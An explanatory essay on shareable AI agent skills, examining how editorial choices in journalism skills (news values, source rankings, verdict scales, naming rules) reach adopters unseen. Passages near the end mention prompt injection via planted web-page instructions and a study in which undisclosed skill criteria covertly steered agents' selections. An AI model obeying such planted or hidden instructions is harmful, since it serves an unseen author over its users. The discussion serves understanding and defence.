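# Values and editorial choices inside shareable agent skills

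## What an agent skill is and how it reaches other people's agents

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent loads when it has a particular kind of task to do, such as filling in PDF forms or reviewing code. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as search, files and code. Writing a simple skill takes no programming, and anyone can publish one for other people to install.

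A journalist who compiles a news digest every morning might write down the routine: where to look, how many stories to keep, and which source to believe when two disagree. They save it in the format for agent skills and post it to a registry, a public site where people find skills. A stranger who wants a morning briefing can then install the skill with a single command and ask their own agent for the news.

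Skills of this sort are easy to find. FMouse tells the agent to be "opinionated about what matters" in *daily news briefing*, a skill with 423 downloads on the registry ClawHub. OpenAI Academy's *Upskill With Skills* (2026) teaches journalists to turn agenda scans and public-record reviews into skills. The open collection *Journalism AI Skills* urges reporters to share theirs because "we compete on journalism, not on tooling". A rule about which source to believe is both journalism and tooling, so the two are not as separate as the slogan assumes.

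The stranger wanted a procedure but also got the journalist's answers to questions that another editor might have settled differently. Each such answer is an embedded judgment, meaning a choice written into a skill, or left out of it, on which informed people could reasonably differ. Which of the author's judgments come with the procedure, and does the adopter (the person or organisation that installs the skill) know about them?

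### The folder and its main file

Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires only one file, named SKILL.md. A skill's author may add scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and assets such as templates or lookup tables. SKILL.md begins with a header of up to six labelled fields, two of them required, followed by instructions in ordinary text.

| Field | Required | Limit | What the author puts there |
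| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `name` | Yes | 64 characters | A short identifier in lowercase letters, numbers and hyphens, matching the folder's name |
| `description` | Yes | 1,024 characters | What the skill does and when to use it |
| `license` | No | None given | The name of a licence, or of a licence file in the folder |
| `compatibility` | No | 500 characters | What the skill needs around it: a particular product, software packages, network access |
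| `metadata` | No | None given | Any further labels and values, such as author and version |
| `allowed-tools` | No | None given | Tools the skill may use with approval in advance (experimental) |

None of the six fields is reserved for the author's judgments. An author who wanted to disclose a ranking of sources could put it under `metadata`, which accepts any label, or in the description. But *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) points out that the description is both the documentation a person reads and the trigger the model matches against a task. The description is limited to 1,024 characters, roughly 170 words, so a sentence about editorial choices leaves less room for the keywords that get the skill picked.

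The specification places "no format restrictions" on the body of a skill, though it recommends step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. A rule that prevents a corrupted file can therefore appear next to a rule that puts company announcements ahead of newspaper reporting, both written as plain instructions, with nothing to mark one as technique and the other as opinion.

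### What loads, and what the adopter sees

An agent reads a skill in three stages, a process the standard calls progressive disclosure, rather than reading it all at installation. This saves space, because a model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, and loading twenty skills in full would waste most of that capacity.

The harness is the program around the model that shows it the available skills, loads them and runs its tools. When a session starts, the harness searches certain folders for SKILL.md files and copies each skill's name and description into a catalogue for the model. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for people who build harnesses, gives a figure of 50 to 100 tokens per skill (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). At this point the model has only the digest skill's name and description, and so does an adopter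 who has read no further.

When the stranger then asks for the morning's news, most harnesses let the model compare the request with the skill descriptions and, if one fits, load the whole SKILL.md. The recommended maximum for the body is 5,000 tokens, or about 500 lines, so the instructions for the digest can be fifty times as long as the skill's catalogue entry. A harness may ask for the user's consent at this point. In the guide, this is listed as one advantage of a special loading tool, not as a requirement. The stranger can also skip the matching and call the skill by name, usually by typing a slash in front of it.

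According to the guide, most harnesses with a special tool for loading skills strip the file's header and pass only the body to the model. The author's name, the version and anything else under `metadata` therefore never reach the model. If an author discloses a choice there, people who open the file can read it, but the agent in these harnesses works only from the body.

Other files load only when the instructions point to them and the task needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the article that introduced the format, describes a PDF skill whose author moved the form-filling instructions into a separate file, `forms.md`. Claude, Anthropic's model, opens that file only when it has a form to fill. It can also run the skill's script for extracting form fields without reading the script. FMouse divides the digest skill in the same way, with some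 general sourcing rules in SKILL.md and the rules for ranking sources in a second file, `editorial-standards.md`.

The adopter is likely to see least at this last stage. The guide advises harness builders to approve skill folders in advance, so that the model can open supporting files without asking the user each time. This is sensible, since having to confirm each file would make skills tiresome to use. But it also means that the agent can open a file that ranks sources, apply the ranking and produce a digest without the adopter ever learning that the file exists.

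In a long session, a harness may cut or summarise older messages to save space. The guide recommends exempting skill text from this. If a builder follows that advice, the harness keeps the skill author's instructions intact but may cut or summarise the adopter's own earlier messages.

Skills are easier to inspect than compiled software. The introductory page of the Agent Skills standard calls the format "self-documenting" because an author or user can open SKILL.md and understand what it does, and ClawHub prints FMouse's SKILL.md on the install page. But the agent can complete all three stages without the adopter having read any of it, and reading SKILL.md would not be enough where the ranking is in another file.

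### Prompts, tool connections and memory files

People had ways of instructing agents before skills, and the differences matter because they determine who knows what the instructions contain.

A prompt, which a user types in the moment, lasts for one conversation, according to Anthropic's *Skills explained* (2025), whereas a skill carries over from one conversation to the next. Someone who types "give me five stories, local politics first" knowingly makes an editorial choice. The same words in an installed skill take effect every time the skill loads, and the person asking for the news may never have seen them.

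A tool connection gives the agent access to a system such as a news database, a calendar or a chat service. The usual standard for these connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic describes MCP as connecting the model to data, and a skill as instructions for using that data. For the digest, the connection would supply ten thousand headlines and the skill would supply the criteria for keeping five. The connection may also reflect judgments, since somebody chose which outlets the database covers, but the skill guides the selection from those outlets' headlines.

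A project memory file, such as CLAUDE.md in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code or its cross-vendor counterpart AGENTS.md, holds standing instructions for one project. Destefanis separates these mechanisms by who decides when each one runs. The harness loads a memory file at every turn, while a skill runs only when the model finds a match or the user calls it. A skill's influence is therefore intermittent and harder to notice. The same agent may follow the journalist's rules when a request resembles the skill's description, but revert to its default behavior when it does not.

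Skills and memory files are advice that a model may ignore, so neither guarantees how an agent will behave. In Destefanis's comparison, only a hook, a command that the harness itself runs at a fixed event, can block an action. The categories are also changing, and Claude Code has largely merged skills with its older slash commands, which are saved prompts that a user calls by name.

### From one company's format to a shared standard

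Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025. Its *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) traces them to work on Claude Code, which handled general knowledge work well but often lacked the procedures needed for business tasks. Within weeks, developers had posted thousands of skills on GitHub and written loaders for other agents, including OpenAI's Codex. On 18 December 2025, Anthropic published the format as an open standard that any agent could use. The developer Simon Willison called the specification "deliciously tiny" and guessed that it would end up with the Agentic AI Foundation.

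GW OSPO's *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), an essay from George Washington University's open-source office, observed in August that publishing a standard does not hand over control of it. Anyone could implement the skill format, but Anthropic still maintained it, with proposals in a discussion thread and no charter or release schedule. On 22 October 2026, ten months after publishing the standard, Anthropic donated the name, logo, code and website to a foundation under the Linux Foundation that it had started with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Engineers from several companies now maintain the standard as individuals. Their proposed roadmap begins with versioned releases, a formal process for proposals, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. It does not mention disclosure of the choices an author makes in a skill.

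### How many skills, and by which routes

At the handover, the foundation reported more than 70 agent platforms, over 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Its announcement, Angie Jones's *Agent Skills*, attributes the skills and installations to a single registry, skills.sh, over seven months. Vercel, the company that runs the registry, did the counting. The registry's front page, *The Agent Skills Directory*, listed 1,522,971 entries in September 2026, and GW OSPO cites community directories with about 1.9 million skills gathered from GitHub. These counts differ enough that "a million" is best taken as an order of magnitude. An installation is a copy put in place, which an agent may never load.

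The average is misleading because installations are distributed very unevenly. *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), an article on the site APIs.io, relays the main finding of Vercel's report, that the top 375 skills account for 62% of installations and nearly half of all skills have been installed exactly once. By those figures, the top 375 average about 460,000 installations each. Journalism skills have far fewer. In May 2026, the skills.sh page for one published collection, *jamditis/claude-skills-journalism*, showed 160 installations for a source-verification skill and 143 for a fact-checking one. The editorial judgments in skills like these currently reach hundreds of adopters.

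Installing a skill from a registry is at least deliberate, but the checks available at that point cover security rather than editorial choices. ClawHub's page for FMouse's skill shows two security scans, both marked "benign". The more detailed one covers credentials, downloads, permissions and whether the instructions stay within the skill's stated purpose. Anthropic's advice on auditing a skill from a less-trusted source also focuses on code, bundled files and outside network connections. A digest skill that ranked every story by its effect on share prices would pass these checks, and should, because it isn't malicious.

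Other routes ask less of the adopter:

- A colleague can share a skill inside Claude. It stays greyed out until the recipient enables it. The recipient cannot edit it, and Anthropic delivers the author's later changes automatically at the next use.
- The owner of an organisation's account can install a skill for everyone. Anthropic enables such skills by default, and members can switch them off.
- A skill can travel inside a software project. Someone who copies the project gets the skill too, and the guide for harness builders suggests loading it only if the user has marked the project as trusted.

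In the last two cases, a person can be working under an author's judgments without having chosen the skill. In the first, the person chooses the skill, but the judgments in it may change later.

Jones sees the appeal of a colleague's skill as access to "the thinking they've already put into the task", and says that people who use it can challenge the guidance and improve it. That is plausible inside a team, where users can easily talk to the author. GW OSPO is more worried about skills shared between strangers. Its essay argues that the people who write skills and the people who use them are different groups, and that users cannot evaluate what they could not have worked out themselves. This argument is strong for the technical expertise the essay has in mind, such as knowing when to shorten the time step in a physics simulation. It is weaker for a news digest, because most adopters could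 say whether they want local politics ahead of start-up funding, provided they knew that someone had already decided it for them.

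## Where editorial judgments sit in a skill's text

An adopter has to read a skill's files to find out what its author has already decided. Joe Amditis of the Center for Cooperative Media, who also created *Source Verification*, publishes a skill called fact-check-workflow that takes an agent from a claim to a verdict. The directory site Agent Skills, which shares its name with the standard, reproduces the whole file as *Fact-check workflow*. A developer who goes by rysweet wrote a much longer skill, a 43-kilobyte guide to analysing events as a reporter would, which the registry Playbooks carries as *journalist-analyst skill*.

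The editorial judgments in these two files and a few others like them cover what counts as news, how sources rank, where a rating falls, and which examples show an agent how to apply a rule. The files leave one large question, whom to name, almost entirely open.

### Mostly prose, with little code

Editorial judgments are in a skill's prose because nearly everything in a skill is prose. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the contents of 84,200 skills from GitHub by function. Workflow instructions appear in 98.2% of the skills, and knowledge (background information and guidance on the subject) appears in 97.8%. Only 14.6% include code scripts. These figures count the skills that contain each component, not how much of the text it takes up. Still, about six in seven skills have no script, so their writers have to use words to ask for what they want done.

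The sample covers only repositories with more than three stars and skill files with more than three commits, so it misses skills that people wrote once and abandoned. Those may well be even simpler.

Huang and colleagues also found that only 35.2% of skills include steps for checking the results. In a coding skill, a crash may reveal a bad instruction, but a news digest that puts the wrong story first produces no error, and people might disagree about whether it was the wrong story. The study's categories don't separate technique from opinion. A ranking of sources and a fact about PDF files would both count as knowledge, so the shares don't show how many of the 84,200 skills contain contestable choices.

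The fact-check-workflow skill contains no code. A security audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *fact-check-workflow* (2026), found only templates and guidelines "for a human-centric workflow" and rated the skill safe. That is correct as a finding about security.

### What counts as news

rysweet lists seven "classic criteria" for judging whether an event is news: timeliness, proximity, impact, prominence, conflict, human interest and novelty. Three modern ones follow: visual appeal, trendiness and shareability. An event that meets more of the criteria counts as more newsworthy. Much of the list resembles the findings of researchers who were describing newspapers, not advising them, though it reads like settled professional knowledge.

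Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, studied how events become news by looking at how four Norwegian newspapers presented crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They proposed twelve factors, eight of which come from the general psychology of perception and which they expected to hold in any culture. One is frequency, the match between the time an event takes and the newspaper's publication schedule. A murder fits between two issues of a daily, while the building of a dam goes unnoticed until its inauguration. They thought the other four factors were culture-bound, though important "at least in the north-western corner of the world". An event is more likely to become news there if it concerns elite nations or elite people, if it looks like the act of particular individuals, or if its consequences are bad.

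The skill's "prominence" is close to Galtung and Ruge's factor about elite people. Their paper presents that factor as an observation about one part of the world, and adds that ordinary people in such a system don't get the chance to represent themselves. The skill instead gives an agent prominence as a reason to rank one story above another. Looking back in *Foreign Correspondence 50 Years Later*, Galtung (2020) separated description from prescription, calling the question of how events become news empirical and the question of why the news prefers the negative "more normative".

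*What Is News?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2001) tested the 1965 factors against stories in three British national dailies and proposed its own list of ten values, including celebrity, entertainment, good news and the newspaper's own agenda. *What is news?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2016) repeated the exercise with ten titles, this time with social media in mind, and expanded the list to fifteen. The slides for a journalism course, *News Values*, include shareability among the additions. The course text, also called *News Values*, cautions that the list best reflects democratic Western societies, because scholars have studied those the most.

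Some of these values hardly need defending, such as timeliness, without which a digest would not be news. Prominence, conflict and shareability are more open to dispute, and an author may choose them without noticing. Harcup and O'Neill's literature review describes a study of Danish television journalists in which Ida Schultz found that some news values are so taken for granted that journalists rarely put them into words.

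Other authors express their editorial judgments as numbers. In *Story Selection*, a newsletter skill, arielperez82 has the agent score each story from 1 to 10 on five criteria and then weight the scores: 30% for audience relevance, 25% for newsworthiness, and 15% each for topic diversity, engagement and narrative strength. Suppose the candidates are a court ruling on polluted drinking water and a profile of a celebrity chef. The ruling gets 6 for relevance, 9 for newsworthiness, 2 for engagement and 3 for narrative. The profile gets 8, 4, 9 and 8, and both get 5 for diversity. The profile wins by 6.7 to 5.55. If the 15% for engagement went to newsworthiness instead, the ruling would win by 6.6 to 5.95.

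Neither set of weights is a mistake. A newsletter that has to keep its subscribers has reason to value engagement, and someone reading up before an election has much less. arielperez82 calls the weights configurable and asks for a written reason for every pick and every exclusion, which makes this choice unusually easy to see. The advice to review the weights each quarter against "reader engagement data" biases the selection more, since it will tend to favour whatever readers already click on.

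In *Daily News Report v3.0*, most of the selection happens before the agent scores anything. The agent starts with the forum Hacker News, a page of machine-learning papers and two blogs, and moves on to a second group of sites only if it has found fewer than 15 good items. None of the ten sources in the file is a general newspaper or broadcaster. A filter keeps "Productivity" and excludes "General Science" and "Overly Academic". These choices suit a programmer who wants something to read, and the description does mention a preset list and technical information. But someone who adopts the skill by its name alone might expect general news, such as election results, which it is unlikely to provide.

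### How sources rank

In fact-check-workflow, Amditis sorts evidence into three grades. Official documents (court records, government reports, filings), primary data and expert consensus count as strong. Named sources with direct knowledge and news coverage from the time count as medium. Off-record sources and social media posts count as weak, and the entry for social media posts includes a reason: "Can be deleted, context matters."

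For most routine checks, this is what a careful editor would want. If the claim is that a court fined a company $2 million, the court's judgment settles it and a post about the fine does not. But an official document is better evidence of what an institution decided than of whether the institution's account of events is true, which matters when a government is party to the dispute. Suppose a police report states that officers fired after a man drew a gun, and a bystander posts a video in which the man's hands are empty. An agent that follows the table literally would treat the report as strong evidence and the video as weak, even though the report comes from the people whose conduct is in question. A reporter can also easily address the stated reason for the video's low grade by saving the video, and the same file recommends archiving web pages for that purpose.

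The file has some safeguards. Amditis asks the agent to search for contradicting evidence and to request comment from anyone whose claims are under review, allowing at least 24 to 48 hours for a reply. But an agent answering a question in a chat is unlikely to wait that long. *Fact-check workflow* also has no rule for lowering a document's grade when its author has a stake in the matter. One checklist puts "Official statements/press releases" under documentary evidence, together with court documents.

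The grades can also overlap. A crime reporter in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *A high stakes beat* prefers to rely on the "vetted" information that authorities share on their own social media accounts. A police department's post is both an official statement and a social media post, so it could receive either grade under the table.

The journalist-analyst skill deals with interested parties more directly. In a worked example about an economic stimulus package, rysweet labels the government an "authoritative but interested party", and a list of pitfalls includes stenography, the uncritical reporting of official statements. However, rysweet ranks documentary evidence above verbal claims, and independent sources above interested parties, without saying which rule takes precedence. If a ministry's written report contradicts an independent witness's verbal account, the model has to decide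 whether to give more weight to the report because it is written or to the witness because they are independent.

A third skill, *Journalism Skill*, ranks sources in six tiers, from primary documents at the top to social media posts at the bottom. It requires two independent sources for every factual claim, except for official documents, on-record statements and direct observation. The exception makes sense for a date of birth in a civil register, but it also allows a reporter to treat a minister's on-record account of a protest as fact without a second source, even though the minister has an interest in how it is described.

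Smaller rules involve the same sort of choice. In Playbooks' *source-verification skill*, Amditis treats older social media accounts as more credible. This catches many throwaway accounts, but it also marks down someone who opens an account to post about soldiers arriving that day. The skill also recommends Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets, as a guide to reliability, so users who follow this advice rely on the opinions of that site's raters.

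A developer called asgraf leaves more of the decision to others in Playbooks' *verify-claims skill*. The agent must first fetch Wikipedia's list of fact-checking websites, then pick three to seven of them, never using one from the section on fraudulent sites. This is a sensible way to cover languages that the author doesn't read. It also means that Wikipedia's editors decide which sites the agent may trust, and that an edit to the list can change the agent's answer while the skill stays the same.

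### Where a rating falls

Giving a verdict at all is a choice. *Redefining objectivity* (Cazzamatta, 2025), a study of 12 fact-checking organisations in four European countries, describes truth verdicts as a challenge to journalism's procedural norms of objectivity. Under those older norms, a reporter can quote both sides, attribute everything and leave the conclusion to the reader.

Skills that have the agent give a verdict use different rating scales. Amditis's summary page, *Fact-check workflow*, lists five ratings from True to False, but the file that the agent loads adds a sixth, "Pants on fire", for claims that are both false and ridiculous. A fact-checking skill on skills.sh uses another scale and adds a confidence score between 0 and 1.

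| Skill | Ratings | Where a claim goes if the evidence is insufficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-check-workflow, for published articles | True, Mostly true, Half true, Mostly false, False, Pants on fire | Nowhere |
| Fact-check-workflow, for internal checks | Verified, False, Unverifiable | Unverifiable |
| Source-verification | Verified true, Likely true, Unverified, Likely false, Verified false | Unverified |
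| Journalist-analyst | Verified, Likely true, Uncertain, Likely false, False | Uncertain |
| The skill on skills.sh | True, Mostly true, Half true, Mostly false, False, Unverifiable | Unverifiable |

Amditis's source-verification skill uses ratings such as "Likely true" to describe how strong the evidence is, while the published scale in fact-check-workflow uses ratings such as "Mostly true" to describe how complete the statement is. An allegation that a mayor accepted a bribe, with no evidence either way, is unverified under source-verification. None of the six ratings on the fact-check-workflow scale fits it, since "False" requires evidence that contradicts the claim. An agent told to pick one of the six has to misuse a rating or depart from the scale.

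Raters also have to use judgment at the boundaries between ratings. A "Mostly true" claim is accurate but needs context, while a "Half true" claim leaves out critical context. Suppose a mayor boasts that unemployment halved during her term, when it also halved in the rest of the country. A rater who thinks the boast is only about the unemployment rate might treat the national figure as useful background and choose "Mostly true", while one who thinks the mayor is taking credit for the drop might treat it as critical context and choose "Half true".

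Philosophers of science call the underlying problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide how much evidence is enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, we would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

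The same reasoning gives a formula for fact-checking. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *a* the harm from endorsing it if it is false, and *b* the harm from failing to endorse it if it is true. Endorsing the claim has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*)*a* is less than *pb*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false endorsement is nine times worse, as it might be for an accusation of fraud, the threshold is 0.9. Only *p* can be estimated from the evidence, so an author who sets one threshold for every claim has taken a position on how bad the mistakes are, perhaps without meaning to.

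Amditis gives high priority to checking claims with "high consequence if wrong". The rating criteria don't include consequences or specify how much evidence a "True" rating requires, so the model determines how much evidence is enough and how much weight to give the consequences of an error.

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do with them. The skills.sh skill partly does this by including a confidence score, but it still gives a verdict as well. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) makes Jeffrey's solution look harder to achieve. Douglas showed that the same risk arises earlier, when researchers choose a method or classify an ambiguous observation, such as a tissue slide that may or may not show a tumour. The table's grade for social media posts is a choice of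 this earlier kind, because it sets how much the video should count before the agent works out its confidence that the man in it was unarmed.

Thresholds also determine how much attention a story gets. In the technology-news skill *daily-news*, the model gives each item up to eight points for substance, and a script can add two for "domain coverage". Items with eight or more points become candidates for a long article, so an item that scored six for substance can qualify alongside one that scored eight. The author evidently anticipated this. In the instructions, the author lets the agent override a score when the bonus has lifted a marginal item, and asks it to record the override for the person who reviews the draft.

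### What the examples teach

An example can settle something that a rule left open. *Journalism Skill* defines independent sources as ones that don't derive from the same original source. Its sample fact-check marks a city's $4.2 billion budget as "confirmed" based on the city's budget proposal and a quote from the finance director. Those two sources are enough for a budget total, and the exception for official documents would cover it anyway. But an agent that copies the pattern could confirm a city's claim that crime has fallen by consulting the police report and then the police chief.

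rysweet's stimulus example includes a warning against "government framing without independent analysis". A few lines later, the recommended approach is to give the "economic conditions justifying stimulus" as context straight away. But the government and its opponents would be arguing about whether those conditions justify the stimulus. The slip is small and surely unintended, but it is in the part of the example that an agent is most likely to imitate.

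The verify-claims skill repeatedly uses the claim that vaccines cause autism as an example. The example shows how to search well, and its sample answer correctly reports that researchers have found no link. It is less useful as a model for hard cases because the fact-checkers all agree. Another scenario, about whether 5G causes COVID-19, is equally one-sided. asgraf tells the agent not to force a conclusion "if the evidence is genuinely mixed", but gives no sample answer for a claim on which good fact-checkers disagree.

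### Whom to name

Five of these skills deal with claims about people: fact-check-workflow, source-verification, journalist-analyst, verify-claims and *Journalism Skill*. None has a rule on naming suspects, victims or minors, though two include a check that all names are spelled correctly.

rysweet comes closest, with a paraphrase of the ethics code of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association. Private people have a greater right to privacy, according to the paraphrase, and journalists should balance the public's need to know against potential harm. This tells the model what to weigh but leaves the weighing to it. If a user asks for the local news and yesterday's paper named a 19-year-old whom police had arrested for shoplifting, the model decides whether the name goes into the digest. It may decide differently tomorrow.

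Some conventions would be easy to add to a skill because few editors would object to them. Writer's Digest's *Crime Reporting 101* lists minors and victims of sexual assault among the people who need to remain anonymous. The training site Media Helping Media considers it a serious breach of ethics to report a man's name based on one woman's hunch.

Naming adult suspects leaves more room for disagreement. In June 2021 the Associated Press stopped naming suspects in brief stories about minor crimes, because it seldom covers what happens to them later, so a name can stay online next to an accusation that prosecutors have long since dropped. Hanley's *Crime in context* reports that the *Idaho Statesman* names suspects only when it has a clear plan to follow up. Every week its criminal justice reporter goes through a spreadsheet of roughly 90 people from its crime stories. A newsroom could also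 defend naming every adult facing charges, on the grounds that the public should know whom the state is prosecuting.

A skill's author would have to adapt the AP and *Statesman* policies for an agent, because both depend on what the newsroom will publish later, and an agent writing a personal digest doesn't plan later coverage. The adapted rule might be to leave out the names of people accused of minor offences unless the user asks about the case.

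A skill needs such a rule even if it also checks facts. The crime reporter interviewed by the Center for Journalism Ethics recalls the man whom investigators identified as a suspect in the Olympic Park bombing in Atlanta but never charged. The reporter advises colleagues to ask why the police are offering a name. Investigators did suspect the man, so a fact-checking skill could have verified that and still left an innocent man's name in the story.

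### The case for putting judgment in

The essay *Skills Are Where Your Judgment Goes* makes a good case for keeping contestable lines in a skill. It compares two skills for answering customer complaints. The first lists steps: pull the ticket history, check the help center, draft a reply, close the ticket. The essay calls this "almost worthless" because a capable model can do those things already. The second records what the team has learned and what it prefers, such as giving away a $50 credit rather than spending an hour of an engineer's time. A better model won't guess that preference, because another company could reasonably have the opposite one.

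Cutting the line wouldn't make the skill neutral, either. According to the essay, a model without instructions on such a trade-off goes ahead with "the most common answer", which reflects other people's preferences. Without rules on naming, for example, the digest will still either include the 19-year-old's name or leave it out. Models also favor some sources over others, so if Amditis's table of evidence were deleted, the model would still rank sources, but adopters would have no written ranking to read and dispute.

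The argument is strongest for a team that writes a skill for its own agent. The essay recommends writing down the judgment that is "specific to you", and that team's skill does contain its own judgment. When a stranger installs the same skill, the $50 rule becomes someone else's answer, which the advice was meant to avoid. To find judgment to write down, the essay recommends watching experts at work and looking for "the places where two good practitioners would choose differently", which is very nearly the definition of an embedded judgment. An author who follows this advice will at some point have a list of the skill's most contestable choices, but the stranger gets only the finished instructions.

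## How an agent turns a skill's text into decisions

Suppose the stranger has installed the journalist's digest skill and types "What's in the news this morning?" The city has just signed a thirty-year contract for its drinking water, and the police have arrested a film star. The journalist wrote the skill months before either event, but its rules may still determine which story comes first. They can do so only if the model picks the skill, treats its text as instructions and follows them, which agents quite often fail to do.

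### From the request to the answer

The model judges from its catalogue of names and descriptions whether the digest skill fits the request, but some descriptions may be left out. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, examined the catalogue in Claude Code, which caps the whole list at 1% of the model's context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). For Claude Opus 5, the cap was 6,000 characters. The researchers installed two similar skills alongside the built-in ones. Under this cap, 95.8% of the lists would have lost at least one of the two descriptions, so they raised it for their experiments. If a user has many skills installed, the model may see only the names of several of them.

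If the model picks the digest skill, it opens SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool or calls a special loading tool. Microsoft provides `load_skill` for the main file and `read_skill_resource` for supporting files. Either way, the journalist's rules are added to the model's context, which already contains the request and will also contain the headlines once the agent fetches them.

A model writes its answer a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it, including the skill's rules. No separate program applies those rules to headlines. A line such as "lead with stories that affect many people" makes the model more likely to open with a story about a water contract, but doesn't guarantee it.

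Some harnesses run a skill in a subagent, a separate session that receives the skill's instructions, does the work and returns a summary. The rules never enter the main conversation, so if the stranger then asks why the arrest came first, the agent that answers may have seen only the summary.

### What authority the text has

The context now holds instructions from several people, including the developer of the harness, the stranger and the journalist. Companies train their models to rank these instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, sets out a chain of command for them to follow. In March 2026, OpenAI said it trains its models to put system messages first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and last whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a file.

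If position alone determined authority, a skill that the model opens with a tool would have less authority than the person asking for the news and the same authority as any web page. Following instructions from a web page is risky because an attacker may have planted them. OpenAI trains its models to resist these attacks, called prompt injections. But a model that ignored every instruction in a tool result would also ignore skills.

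Harness builders get around this by vouching for skills higher up in the model's instructions. The Agent Skills guide advises them to put a short instruction on how and when to use skills next to the catalogue, often in the system prompt. It also suggests wrapping the loaded text in tags so the model can distinguish it from the rest of the conversation. In effect, the skill's text gets its authority from the builder's instruction and the adopter's decision to install it, not from the journalist.

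A developer can also insert a skill's text into the prompt. If it goes into the developer's message, the journalist's ranking of stories takes priority over the stranger's request. The author of a line in SKILL.md therefore can't know whether it will have more or less authority than the user, because that varies by product.

The order of authority settles conflicts between instructions, but editorial judgments usually don't involve a conflict. The question "What's in the news this morning?" contradicts nothing in the skill. OpenAI says that its chain of command also covers underspecified instructions, which are common when an agent has to fill in details by itself. The skill supplies those details. If the stranger had typed "local politics first", that request should have overridden a skill that the model had opened with a tool and that led with celebrity news. But people can only overrule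 a skill's rule if they suspect that it exists.

### Choice as a weighted sum

The choice of a lead story is easier to analyse as a weighted sum, although this is a simplification for most skills. The newsletter skill by arielperez82 does use this method. Its weights add up to 1, and the story with the highest total leads.

Here are invented scores for the two stories, with totals under two sets of weights. The weights are in the order of the criteria.

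| Story | Consequence | Prominence | Novelty | Total with weights 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water contract | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Celebrity arrest | 2 | 9 | 6 | 3.9 | 6.7 |

The contract's first total, for example, is 0.6 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.5. The facts and scores are the same in both columns, but the lead story changes.

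Comparing the stories one criterion at a time shows where it changes. The contract is 6 points ahead on consequence, 7 behind on prominence and 1 behind on novelty. If novelty keeps its weight of 0.3, the contract leads whenever the weight on consequence is above 0.4. Two editors who chose 0.35 and 0.45 would seem to largely agree, but they would lead with different stories that morning. Novelty barely affects the result because the stories score almost the same on it. An adopter could therefore use a skill for weeks without noticing one of its weights, until the candidates differ on that criterion.

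The weighted sum is a simplification. Few authors state their weights. Most write something closer to rysweet's list of news values, so the model has to supply the weights as well as the scores. Different scores can also change the ranking. With weights of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.3, the contract wins by 0.65, but a model that rated the contract's consequence 6 instead of 8 would lead with the arrest. Some rules, such as one against naming minors, don't fit a sum because they shouldn't be traded off against novelty. A model may also produce a ranking without doing any arithmetic.

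The example shows why the output is a poor guide to the criteria. A digest that leads with the arrest is perfectly good, but the stranger can't tell from it whether the arrest came first because of the author, the model or the morning's events. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Finger on the Scale* that undisclosed criteria in a skill could shift agents' selections while their outputs stayed valid.

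### Whether the agent opens the skill

None of this applies if the agent never reads the file. In *OpenSkillEval*, Ying, Ai and colleagues (2026) installed popular skills as a user would, in the folders where agents look for them, and assigned the agents ordinary jobs such as making slides, posters, websites, charts and reports. In a random sample of 100 tasks per agent, the agents opened SKILL.md in only about 48% of runs on average. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the study, opened it in about 20%.

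The researchers then added an explicit instruction to use the skill, which raised the average to 94%. Agents also reached the file after 3.3 steps instead of 4.4. Opus 4.6 still opened the skill selectively, in more than 95% of slide tasks but in fewer than half of the chart and report tasks. Ying and colleagues think it consults a skill only when it predicts the skill will help.

That would be sensible for charts, but it could be a problem for a news digest. A capable model can write a digest without help, so it may not open the skill, and then it wouldn't use the journalist's ranking. The stranger would get the model's own selection, including any preference it has for certain sources, and might well credit that selection to the journalist.

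But more capable models sometimes open skills more often. When Yan and colleagues installed two suitable skills at once, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 used neither in 56.4% of runs, compared with 15.5% for Opus 5, a newer and much stronger model.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *SkillsBench* that finding the skill is usually not what holds agents back. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement with *OpenSkillEval*. Contributors to SkillsBench wrote difficult tasks that require specialist knowledge, and the organisers rejected any on which skills made no measurable difference. Agents had more reason to look for help on these tasks than when making a poster.

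An agent that opens SKILL.md may still miss part of the skill. It could load FMouse's digest skill, follow the general instructions and never open the second file, which holds the rules for ranking sources.

### What the agent does with the text

Adherence is the share of a skill's applicable instructions that an agent carries out. To study it, Ying and colleagues had a model break each skill into steps, compare the steps with a record of the run, and mark each one as followed, skipped or contradicted. Agents that had read the file still skipped steps, and sometimes did something quite different from what the skill prescribed. Explicitly telling agents to use the skill made them open the file far more often, but they still departed from its instructions in these ways.

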